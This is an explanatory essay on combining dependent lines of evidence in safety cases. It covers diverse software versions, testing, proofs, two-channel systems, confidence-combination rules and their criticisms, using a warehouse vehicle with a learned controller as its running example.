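The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the program needed the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three programming languages. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of them, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

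A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can usually outvote it. Without that program, the average before voting would have been about 173, so voting helped much less with the mistakes that programs had in common.

Engineers cannot easily test whether two very reliable programs fail independently. To show with 99% confidence that both programs fail together on fewer than one input in a million, they would need about 4.6 million tests without a double failure. Those tests would directly establish how rarely the programs fail together, so the engineers would no longer need to assume independence. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot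 justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require.

### Code checking and testing in railway signalling

A safety case usually has several lines of evidence about one system, whereas N-version programming has several versions of the system. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to methods of finding faults in a single program. Here θ_A(i) is the probability that method A misses fault i. The probability that methods A and B both miss a random fault is again the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, with the averages and covariance taken over the faults that the program might contain.

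A fault that survives one round of code checking is probably hard to find by code checking. If engineers apply the same method twice, the covariance between the two rounds' chances of missing a fault becomes a variance, so the second round finds fewer faults than it would if the rounds were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists trained one group of computer science students to check code by reading it and another group to test programs by running them. Each group examined two simulated signalling programs, and the psychologists had planted eight faults in each program, copied from faults they had seen at real signalling contractors. After some exclusions, the experiment had results from 27 checkers and 36 testers.

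| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| A checker and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| A checker and a tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The participants worked alone, so the figures for pairs are calculated. The figure for a checker and a tester is the product of the two groups' miss rates for each fault, averaged over the eight faults.

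In program 2, a checker and a tester together missed fewer faults than they would have if their misses were independent, because the faults that were hard for one group to find were often easy for the other. For instance, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another.

The type of fault explains part of this pattern. Four of the 16 faults involved labels that describe a train's route over sections of track. Checkers missed 70% of these faults, while testers missed 29%. For the other 12, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

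Each program had two label faults and six others, so the fault types alone can't explain why only program 2 did better than independence. Program 1 happened to contain a fault that was easy for both groups, which no checkers and only 14% of testers missed. Without that fault, program 1 would also have done better than independence, because a checker and a tester would both miss 22.7% of the remaining faults, compared with 24.5% under independence.

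The result is weak evidence about how well checking and testing complement each other in industry, because one fault in eight can reverse it. The experiment does show that two methods together can miss fewer faults than they would if their failures were independent. It also shows that combining different methods can be worthwhile even when they don't achieve this. In program 1, a checker and a tester missed fewer faults than two checkers or two testers, even though the covariance was slightly positive.

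Littlewood and colleagues prove that if repeating one method would be as effective as repeating the other, using both methods is better than repeating either. Otherwise, the best choice depends on the faults. If half of the faults had involved route labels, two testers would have missed 19.2%, slightly fewer than the 19.4% missed by a checker and a tester.

An assessor can do a similar calculation for a proof and a test campaign by listing the types of error that could make the warehouse vehicle dangerous. With invented figures, it might look like this:

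| Type of error | Share of errors | Proof misses | Tests miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The braking logic is wrong in a rare situation | 60% | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| There is a mistake in the code around the proved part | 30% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Workers do something that the simulator leaves out | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All errors | 100% | 43% | 67% | 15.7% |

If the proof and the tests missed errors independently, 29% of errors would escape both. The actual share is lower, so the two methods complement each other well. But nearly two thirds of the errors that escape both are of the third type, so two methods can share a serious weakness even when they miss fewer errors in common than independent methods would.

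These figures count errors regardless of how much harm each one does. To estimate the effect on safety, the assessor should weight each error by the dangerous failures it would cause. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formulas then apply.

### Testing two versions on the same suite

The way engineers test two programs can make them dependent, even when the programs are conditionally independent given the input. Popov and Littlewood studied what happens when engineers test two versions of a program and repair the faults they find. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that the tests detect every failure, every repair works and no repair introduces a new fault.

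Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly chosen program still fails on input x after testing and repair with t, a suite of test inputs. This probability depends on t because only some suites expose the fault that causes the failure. Let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x, t) over all the suites the testers might have chosen.

If each version has its own separately chosen suite, the probability that both still fail on x is ζ(x)². If both versions have the same suite, the probability for that suite is ξ(x, t)², and averaging over the possible suites gives

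P(both fail on x) = E[ξ(x, T)²] = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

where T is the randomly chosen suite. This is the same step as in Eckhardt and Lee's derivation, with suites in place of inputs. The versions now fail dependently even on a known input, unless every suite would be equally effective against failures on that input. Averaging over the inputs as well gives

P(both fail) = (E[ζ])² + Var(ζ) + E[Var(ξ)]

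The first term is the value under independence. The second arises because some inputs remain harder than others after testing, and the third comes from using the same test suite.

Suppose two detection programs each have a 20% chance, independently, of failing to recognise a kneeling worker. A test suite has a 50% chance of including a kneeling worker, in which case the engineers find and repair the fault if it exists. After testing, each program has a 10% chance of still failing. With separate suites, both still fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With a common suite, both fail only if the suite has no kneeling worker and both programs started with the fault, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%.

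If running tests takes few resources, engineers can run both suites on both programs instead of keeping the suites separate. In this example, the probability that both programs fail stays at 1%, while each program's own chance of failing falls from 10% to 5%.

In back-to-back testing, engineers run two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ. This avoids the need for a test oracle, but it does not detect the error when both versions give the same wrong answer. In the worst case, where every double failure is identical, the testing improves each version but does not reduce double failures. After enough testing, the versions would agree on every input, including those where both are wrong.

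Something similar could happen in a safety case if the team compares its proof with its tests and corrects whichever seems mistaken until they agree. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it removes only those that make the two disagree. Agreement reached this way is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt.

Popov and Littlewood suggest that other common influences work the same way. If one team asks about an ambiguity in the specification and the manager sends the answer to every team, a correct answer removes a fault from all versions and a wrong one adds a fault to all of them. Salako and Strigini therefore treat isolation between teams as a trade-off. Withholding a correction to keep the teams isolated could leave the same error in every version.

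### Training and testing on one distribution

Training a controller is a little like testing and repairing a program, because the controller gets better at handling the situations in its data. If the developers then test it on the same tasks, good results are weak evidence of how it will perform in other situations. Developers usually address this by drawing new test tasks from the same distribution. In Popov and Littlewood's model, drawing the test suites separately removes the third term in the formula.

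But the second term, Var(ζ), remains and can grow. Training makes the situations in the simulator easier, but a situation that the simulator omits, such as a running worker, stays as hard as before, so the gap between easy and hard situations widens.

Suppose that two teams each train a controller on their own data from one simulator, and that a worker runs in 1% of real tasks:

| | Before training | After training |
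|---|---|---|
| Failure probability if nobody runs | 10% | 0.01% |
| Failure probability if somebody runs | 50% | 50% |
| Average failure probability | 10.4% | 0.51% |
| Probability that both controllers fail | 1.24% | 0.25% |
| Ratio to the figure for independent failures | 1.1 | 96 |

Training makes each controller fail about 20 times less often, but double failures become only five times rarer. Assuming that the controllers fail independently would have been nearly harmless before training but badly misleading afterwards.

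Other parts of the theorem do not carry over to machine learning. It concerns two versions of a program, while a safety case usually covers one controller, and the question is whether the tests would reveal the failures that remain after training. The theorem also assumes perfect repairs, whereas training may reduce a failure without eliminating it and may make the controller worse at something it used to do well. The formula therefore gives a reason for dependence, but only experiments on trained systems can measure how strong it is.

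### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby make the strongest case for combining a proof with tests in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). Their work began with the protection of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be perfect, meaning that no design fault would ever make it fail.

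Let p_A be the probability that channel A, the complex one, fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that channel B, the simple one, is imperfect, so that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

If channel A fails, the demand was probably difficult, which makes channel B more likely to fail on it too. But the demand does not change whether B has a fault somewhere, so A's probability of failure can be multiplied by B's probability of imperfection. This removes the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula, but the resulting bound is pessimistic because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

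If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Random testing can support the figure for A, and a proof the figure for B.

In the warehouse, A could be the learned controller and B a simple emergency brake that has its own sensor and stops the vehicle if anybody comes too close. The developers would test the controller and prove the brake correct. They would also have to check that unnecessary stops do not create new dangers, because either channel can now stop the vehicle.

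Littlewood and Rushby also apply the idea to a single piece of software. Its probability of failure is at most the probability that it is imperfect times the probability that it fails if it is imperfect. A proof can help with the first factor and tests with the second. This argument would be hard to make for a large neural network, because few engineers would claim that such a network might be perfect.

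### Where dependence returns

Multiplying p_A by p_B is valid for somebody who knows both numbers. A real assessor has only beliefs about them, and has to average the product over those beliefs:

E[p_A × p_B] = E[p_A] × E[p_B] + Cov(p_A, p_B)

The covariance is now between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues make the same distinction in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where the product bound accounts for dependence between the channels' failures but not between the assessor's beliefs.

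For example, an assessor may be 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, channel A's probability of failure, p_A, is 0.0005 and channel B's, p_B, is 0.005. If they did not, both are 11 times as high. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01. Multiplying them gives 0.00001, but the average of the product p_A × p_B is about 0.00003. If channel A then fails in a test, it becomes more likely that the developers misunderstood the requirements, so the assessor should have less confidence in channel B too.

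Even a valid proof does not establish perfection in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, because the specification may be wrong. An assessor who sets p_B equal to the probability of a mistake in the proof ignores that possibility.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the assessor's beliefs should depend on each other only through causes common to both channels, such as a shared mechanism or a misunderstood requirement. They give these causes a probability C and pessimistically assume that, if one is present, the system fails on every demand. If C covers all the dependence, then

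P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for the two channels when no common cause is present. Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible and cautious value for C in a well-designed system. With P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the bound is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Making the proof 100 times more trustworthy would reduce the total only to about one in 100,000.

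The warehouse developers would find it much harder to justify such a small C if the controller's tests and the brake's proof both relied on the traffic simulator. If the chance of a common error were 1%, the bound would be about 1%, roughly 1,000 times the product of P_A and P_B. If a common error could cause failures in at most one task in 100, the bound would fall to about 0.00011, which is still 11 times the product.

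An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows how a mistaken requirement can defeat a separate monitor. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one it rated as healthier, but a fault stopped that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had failed.

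Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a flawed idea of what made a computer healthy. Proving that each component met its requirements would not have helped, because the error was in the requirements. They recommend that monitors check the claims in the safety case itself, such as the claim that each tank has enough fuel. The warehouse brake should likewise respond to people in danger instead of checking whether the controller is following its own half-metre rule.

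An assessor who cannot describe how their beliefs about the two channels depend on each other can use a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The assessor has less confidence in this combined claim than in either of its parts.

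## Choosing a rule for combining the evidence

The calculations so far concerned lines of evidence that all support the same claim, such as a proof and a test campaign. If somebody finds a mistake in the proof, the tests may still justify the claim. Safety cases also contain claims that rest on several smaller claims, called subclaims, all of which have to be true. For example, the warehouse vehicle brakes for a person only if its sensors detect the person and its brakes then stop it in time.

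An assessor has to decide which situation applies before using any formula. A simple check is to suppose that one item is wrong and everything else holds, then ask whether the claim still has any support.

### How dependence affects the result

Suppose the assessor has 90% confidence in each of two items. The combined confidence depends on how the errors in them are related:

| How the errors are related | Both subclaims must hold | Two lines support one claim |
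|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 80% | 100% |
| They are independent | 81% | 99% |
| They always occur together | 90% | 90% |

Positive dependence, the tendency of errors to occur together, helps when both subclaims must hold. If detection and braking fail in the same situations, fewer situations involve any failure. But positive dependence hurts when two lines of evidence support one claim, because the claim loses its support only if both are wrong at once, and positive dependence makes that more likely.

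If errors are positively dependent, assuming independence therefore overstates the doubt for subclaims and understates it for lines of evidence. The relative error can also be larger for lines of evidence. The doubt for the two subclaims is between 10% and 20% whatever the dependence, while the doubt for the two lines can be ten times the 1% calculated by assuming independence.

### Rules for subclaims that must all hold

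The simplest rule is the product of confidences:

confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

where c₁ to cₙ are the assessor's confidences in the subclaims. It assumes that the subclaims are independent. With 95% confidence in the vehicle's detection and 90% in its braking, the result is 85.5%.

The sum of doubts needs no assumption about dependence:

doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where each d is the doubt about one subclaim. Doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most 15%, so the confidence is at least 85%. It also cannot exceed 90%, the confidence in the weaker subclaim. These two limits are Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. They are the tightest limits available to somebody who knows the individual probabilities but nothing about how they are related.

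The product and the sum of doubts usually give similar answers when the doubts are small. For 20 subclaims at 99% confidence each, the product is 81.8% and the sum of doubts guarantees at least 80%. An assessor who uses the sum of doubts therefore loses less than two percentage points of confidence and does not have to justify assuming independence.

If the subclaims build on one another, the assessor can estimate confidence in each one given that the earlier ones are true:

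confidence = P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first and second)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to three subclaims from Barrett and colleagues' case about cyber risk, where 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 gives about 22%. The doubts in the same three subclaims sum to 1.15, so adding doubts guarantees no confidence above zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for whole safety cases. They now limit these rules to special circumstances, because the confidence in the top claim always came out very low. That objection is fair if the assessor applied the rules to lines of evidence that support one another. But low confidence is correct if the claim needs 20 uncertain things to all be true.

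### Rules for lines that support one claim

For independent lines of evidence, the usual rule is the product of doubts:

doubt = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

Under the Fréchet bounds, the combined confidence is now at least the confidence in the best single line of evidence, and at most the sum of the confidences or 100%, whichever is lower.

Combined confidence can vary widely depending on how much the lines of evidence overlap. If an assessor has 49% confidence from each of two lines, multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%. The true figure could be as low as 49%, if one line covers only what the other covers, or as high as 98%, if they don't overlap.

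An assessor who can estimate the correlation ρ between the errors in two lines can use a formula between these extremes:

doubt = d₁d₂ + ρ√(d₁(1 − d₁)d₂(1 − d₂))

If two lines of evidence have doubts of 5% and 10%, assuming independence gives a combined doubt of 0.5%. A correlation of only 0.1 more than doubles it, to about 1.15%. The highest possible correlation for these doubts is about 0.69, which raises the combined doubt to 5%, the same as for the stronger line alone. The confidence that two subclaims both hold is the product of their individual confidences plus the same correlation term.

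The product of doubts also counts the assessor's starting confidence more than once, even when the items of evidence are independent, as in the example from Littlewood and Wright. Bloomfield and Rushby's method is open to this objection because they define confidence in an item of evidence as the probability of the claim given that evidence.

Bayes' rule avoids the double counting. If two lines are independent once one knows whether the claim is true, then

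odds after both = (odds after the first × odds after the second) / starting odds

where the odds are confidence divided by doubt. Confidences of 95% and 90% correspond to odds of 19 and 9. If the assessor started at 50%, or odds of 1, the combined odds are 171, which means 99.4% confidence. That is close to the 99.5% from the product of doubts. But if the assessor already had 80% confidence before seeing either line, the starting odds were 4, and the combined confidence is only 97.7%.

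### Bloomfield and Rushby's method

Bloomfield and Rushby published a method for choosing among these rules in December 2025. It is part of Assurance 2.0, their approach to building safety cases. Assessors first look for defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn the argument, and check that each claim follows logically from its subclaims. They calculate confidence only once they judge the argument sound.

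To picture the calculation, imagine every scenario in which the claim would be false. Each line of evidence rules out some of these scenarios, and the combined confidence depends on how many remain. The assessor works upwards from the evidence and picks a rule at each step according to how the subclaims relate to one another. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules for three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

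| Rule | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must hold, and the dependence is unknown | 55% |
| Product of confidences | All must hold, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Chain rule | Each builds on the earlier ones (89% for the second and 95% for the third, given those before) | 76.1% |
| Weighted average | Each covers a separate part of the problem (weights of 50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
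| Best single line | One line covers everything the others do | 90% |
| Product of doubts | They support one claim independently | 99.7% |

The same three figures can thus support any result from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the rule used to combine them. A developer who reports only the inputs and the final result leaves out that rule, which is the most important choice.

A weighted average is correct if exactly one of several conditions will apply, as when the next delivery takes place on either a dry floor or a wet one. Bloomfield and Rushby also use it for hazards, with 60% of the risk in one hazard, 30% in another and 10% in everything else. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the respective subclaims then average 90.5%. But if the claim is that the developers have dealt with all the hazards, every subclaim must hold, so confidence cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three.

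Each step can also have a sideclaim, a condition that must be true for the reasoning to work. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result of the step by confidence in the sideclaim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. The doubts multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The sideclaim is that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, and the assessor has 90% confidence in that. The overall result is

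0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 89.5%

This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the developers could apparently raise confidence in their program by removing the second line of evidence from the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby take the result to show that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. A better explanation is that multiplying gives no credit at all if the lines turn out to be dependent. In that case the assessor would lose the benefit of combining them, but would still have the tests. The general formula is

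confidence = 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × r

where r is the confidence that remains if the lines are not independent. The answer depends on r:

| Confidence that remains without independence | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| 0%, as multiplying implies | 89.55% |
| 50%, as if the assessor knew nothing | 94.55% |
| 95%, from the better line alone | 99.05% |

The middle row uses a formula mentioned in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025). The paper advises against the formula because it suggests more precision than the assessor's knowledge can support.

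The four figures in this example measure different things. The confidence is 99.5% if the lines are certainly independent. The Fréchet floor, which holds whatever the dependence, is 95%. Averaging these two figures, weighted by the assessor's 90% confidence in independence, gives 99.05%. This average assumes that the separate figures of 95% and 90% would be the same whether or not the lines are independent. The last figure, 89.5%, is the probability that the lines are independent and at least one of them supports a true conclusion, not the probability that the claim is true.

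Multiplying is reasonable for other sideclaims. If the team tested and analysed an old version of the program, both lines of evidence may be irrelevant to the current one. An assessor should therefore state the two conditions separately. With 99% confidence that the evidence concerns the right version and 90% confidence in independence, the result is 0.99 × 0.9905, or about 98.1%.

The Fréchet floor also assumes that evidence only rules out scenarios, so a good result can never lower confidence in the safety claim. In Littlewood and Wright's reversals, a good result does lower it. If a result is surprisingly good, the assessor should use Bayes' rule instead of relying on the floor.

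### Bayesian networks

When several facts influence one another, none of the short formulas fits well, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. For two lines of evidence, E₁ and E₂, that share an assumption A, the network calculates

P(claim, E₁, E₂) = Σ P(A) × P(claim | A) × P(E₁ | claim, A) × P(E₂ | claim, A)

where Σ adds up the cases in which A is true and false. Dividing by the same sum for the claim and its opposite together gives the confidence. The earlier warehouse calculation was a small network of this kind. It left 5.0% doubt after two passes, while multiplying the separate doubts would have given 0.8%.

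A network can also show where better evidence would help. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers derive a test oracle from a specification, so a wrong specification nearly always means a wrong oracle. A faulty system passes the tests 33% of the time, and a system that fails them still has a 59% chance of being correct. If the engineers start testing only after establishing that the specification is testable, these figures fall to 13% and 36%. (The results correspond to a wrong oracle passing a faulty system 86% of the time. The published table of inputs has 30%, which would make the chance of a faulty system passing about 14% without the check and 8% with it.)

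The drawback is that somebody has to supply all these probabilities and decide which facts influence which. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that software cannot derive the network from the safety argument, because an argument diagram does not record those dependencies.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic

In ordinary probability, 90% confidence in a claim implies a 10% probability that it is false. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave that 10% uncommitted. For each line of evidence about a claim, the assessor divides a total weight of 1 among "true" (t), "false" (f) and "don't know" (u). Belief in the claim is t, and its plausibility is t + u. If t = 0.9 and u = 0.1, belief is 0.9 and plausibility is 1.

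Dempster's rule combines two lines by multiplying their weights, discarding the combinations that contradict each other and rescaling the rest:

belief = (t₁t₂ + t₁u₂ + u₁t₂) / (1 − t₁f₂ − f₁t₂)

For two lines with t = 0.9 and u = 0.1, this gives 0.99, the same as the product of doubts. The rule also assumes that the sources are independent, so it would still give 0.99 if both lines came from the same faulty simulator.

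Discarding contradictions can produce strange results. Suppose one engineer investigating a collision gives a weight of 0.99 to a sensor fault and 0.01 to a brake fault, while another gives 0.99 to a software fault and 0.01 to a brake fault. If only one fault can be responsible, Dempster's rule gives the brake fault a weight of 1, meaning certainty, even though both engineers thought it very unlikely.

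Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, also uses belief, disbelief and uncertainty, but connects them to amounts of evidence. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, a common version sets

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eighteen favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If two independent teams each have 18 such observations, the assessor adds the observations together, and belief rises to 36/38, or about 0.95. If both teams watched the same 18 events, the assessor should average the two opinions, which leaves belief at 0.9.

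This makes the choice about dependence explicit, but the assessor still has to know which case applies. Both theories are mainly useful for distinguishing a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider them a poor fit for arguments whose logic somebody has already checked, and think the many competing combination rules are a sign that the details are still unsettled.

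### Pooling correlated estimates

Sometimes several lines of evidence estimate the same quantity, such as the vehicle's stopping distance, and the natural way to combine them is to take an average. If there are n equally precise estimates, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of independent estimates has variance σ²/n, so the correlated estimates are worth

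n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 3/2.2, or about 1.36. Ten are worth about 1.56, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.6, or 1.67.

Suppose three teams estimate the stopping distance, each with a standard error of 30 centimetres. The average of their estimates would have a standard error of about 17 centimetres if their errors were independent, but about 26 centimetres if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. That correlation can arise if 60% of the variance comes from something all three teams share, such as a badly calibrated speed sensor. Averaging reduces only the other 40%, so a separate calibration of the sensor would help more than a fourth team.

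This formula applies to estimates of a quantity, not to confidence figures. If three independent lines of evidence each give 90% confidence in a claim, their average is still 90%, although together they may justify much higher confidence.

### When varied evidence confirms less

All the rules for combining supporting lines of evidence seem to favour variety, since varied lines are less likely to share errors. The general principle, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Hartmann and Bovens found exceptions in a model where a broken instrument gives positive results at random.

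Claveau and Grenier object in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that two reports from the same broken instrument should err in the same direction. In their model, an unreliable source gives either only positive reports or only negative ones. They also separate two ways evidence can vary. The sources may be unreliable for different reasons, or they may test different consequences of the hypothesis.

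One of their numerical examples can be put in medical terms. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. The disease independently causes each of two symptoms in 33% of the people who have it, and each symptom occurs in 1% of people without it. A laboratory that tests for the symptoms has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 33% chance of reporting everything as positive, and otherwise it reports everything as negative.

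One positive report raises the probability of the disease to 79%. A second positive report from the same laboratory on the same symptom leaves it at 79%, because the laboratory would have repeated its result in any case. If the second positive report is on the other symptom instead, the probability falls to 67%. Only about one in nine patients with the disease has both symptoms, so the probability that the laboratory reports everything as positive, which rose from 8% to 39% after the first report, now rises to 67%.

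The effect can occur even when separate laboratories run the tests. In another example, two positive reports on the same consequence give 85%, while two on different consequences give 79%.

For sources that are reliable or unreliable together, testing different consequences confirms more only if

rpq + α(1 − r)(p + q − 1) > 0

where r is the probability that the source is reliable, α is the probability that an unreliable source always reports positives, and p and q are the probabilities of the consequence if the hypothesis is true and false. The sum can be negative only if p + q is less than 1. In the medical example p + q is just 0.34, because the symptoms are rare even among people with the disease.

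A safety case can have the same problem if safe systems often fail a check. Suppose a proof tool succeeds for only one safe controller in three, because it usually runs out of time on the others. If two proofs of different properties both succeed at the first attempt, somebody should check whether the tool accepts everything. If a safe system almost always passes, as in the first warehouse calculation, p is close to 1 and checking something different helps.

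In this model, sources always confirm a hypothesis more strongly when their reasons for being unreliable are completely separate than when they share all of them. But making those reasons only partly more separate can lower confirmation. When the sources test fully independent consequences, this happens for about 12% of the possible combinations of inputs. Claveau and Grenier say that this share is not a probability, since some combinations may be much more common than others. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis works as a rule of thumb with exceptions. An assessor who expects variety to help should therefore be able to say which shared error it removes.

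### Criticism of quantified confidence

Some safety engineers doubt that anyone should calculate confidence at all. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 techniques for NASA. Most came with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. When Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly, nine of the techniques gave implausible answers. They had no suitable example to change for the other three.

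In some cases, strong evidence hid a serious problem. One technique, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, rated the argument for a system with 21 hazards at 0.80 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with evidence that mostly pointed the other way, the rating fell only to 0.77. When they then grouped 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the rating dropped to 0.08.

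Another technique started from 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete and gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. With only 0.1% confidence in the list, it still gave 86.4%. A third technique checked for information about the competence of the people who compiled a hazard log. A long record of incompetence would pass this check, because it is information about their competence.

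Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any technique worked in practice. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. When they rated the same argument twice, their ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the technique's predictions missed their ratings by about as much. The researchers had apparently used the same ratings to set up the technique and to test it. In a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 expected another technique to improve accuracy, but the survey did not measure whether it did.

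Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these failures because they check the logic first. An assessor with only 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument before calculating anything. Even if the assessor went on, multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim would reduce 90% confidence to 0.09%.

This answers the hazard-list example well but is less convincing about hidden weaknesses. Suppose a safety case has 19 subclaims at 95% confidence and one at 60%, and the assessors accept the weak one as probably true. An equally weighted average gives 93%, but if the main claim requires every subclaim to be true, confidence in it cannot exceed 60%. The logical check helps only if the assessors set a high enough threshold for accepting a subclaim, and the choice of combining rule also matters.

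The objection about dividing hazards has a clearer answer. Averaging two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence gives 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since each part of a divided test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. A simpler remedy is to give the ten parts a combined weight of 50%, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

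Neither remedy shows that the resulting figures are accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to find out:

- Give several people the same argument and see if they reach similar figures.
- Give several people the same system, let them write different acceptable arguments for it, and see if the figures still agree.
- Compare past figures with later accidents and incidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby report no such test of their own method. They recommend the method for comparing arguments, deciding where to focus effort and testing how much an assumption matters. Words can mislead too. They cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently.

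### Keeping different evidence separate

Hafver and colleagues propose rating each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. Assessors call a claim true or false only if they have strong knowledge, which requires consistent evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation of it, a trustworthy source and a sound method. If the justification for a step is not established, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the rest of the evidence is.

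Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The tool finds as many cracks as experts do from the same photographs. But experts might find more when they inspect the structure in person, and nobody has settled this, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection stays uncertain. Under their method, a high score on the photographs can't outweigh the missing comparison. The drawback is that one small uncertainty has the same effect as a large one. The method has also not yet been tested on real safety cases.

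Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that proofs, statistical results, simulations and field observations differ too much for a single confidence score. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also advises against one, because each kind of evidence has its own limits. Operating experience, for example, covers only what the system happened to encounter. An operator given a score of 95% cannot tell whether to worry about a new floor surface or shift pattern.

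Whoever decides whether to deploy the system will still have to weigh the evidence somehow, and a calculation at least lets others see and challenge how they did it. It seems best to report the separate results and a combined range, with the assumptions behind each end of the range. In the example with 95% and 90%, the developers could report at least 95% confidence under any dependence between the lines of evidence and 99.5% if the lines are independent, then give their reasons for believing in independence.

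### Matching the rule to what the assessor knows

An assessor can start with the first row of this table and move to a later row only with evidence that its requirements are met. In the warehouse, the proof, the tests and the training guarantee share a known simulator, so a Bayesian network fits best.

| What the assessor knows | Every subclaim must hold | Several lines support one claim |
|---|---|---|
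| Nothing about how the errors are related | Sum of doubts | Confidence in the best single line |
| Good reasons to think the errors are independent | Product of confidences | Bayes' rule, or the product of doubts if the starting confidence was near 50% |
| The correlation between two errors | Product of confidences plus the correlation term | Product of doubts plus the correlation term |
| Only a probability that the errors are independent | Weighted average of the results in the first two rows | Weighted average of the results in the first two rows |
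| A shared assumption and its probability | Bayesian network | Bayesian network |
| Confidence in each subclaim given the earlier ones | Chain rule | Does not apply |
| The correlation between estimates of one quantity | Does not apply | Average, counted as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates |
| Too little to justify any number | Three-valued logic: true only if all are true | Three-valued logic: true if at least one line gives strong support |

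## Checking shared assumptions and making evidence more diverse

No combining rule can remove doubt that several lines of evidence share. To reduce it, the developers have to find out whether the shared assumption is true, or find evidence that doesn't need it. They can work in this order:

1. Rank the shared assumptions by how much doubt each one contributes.
2. Test the most important one directly.
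3. Look for evidence that would still support the claim if that assumption were false.
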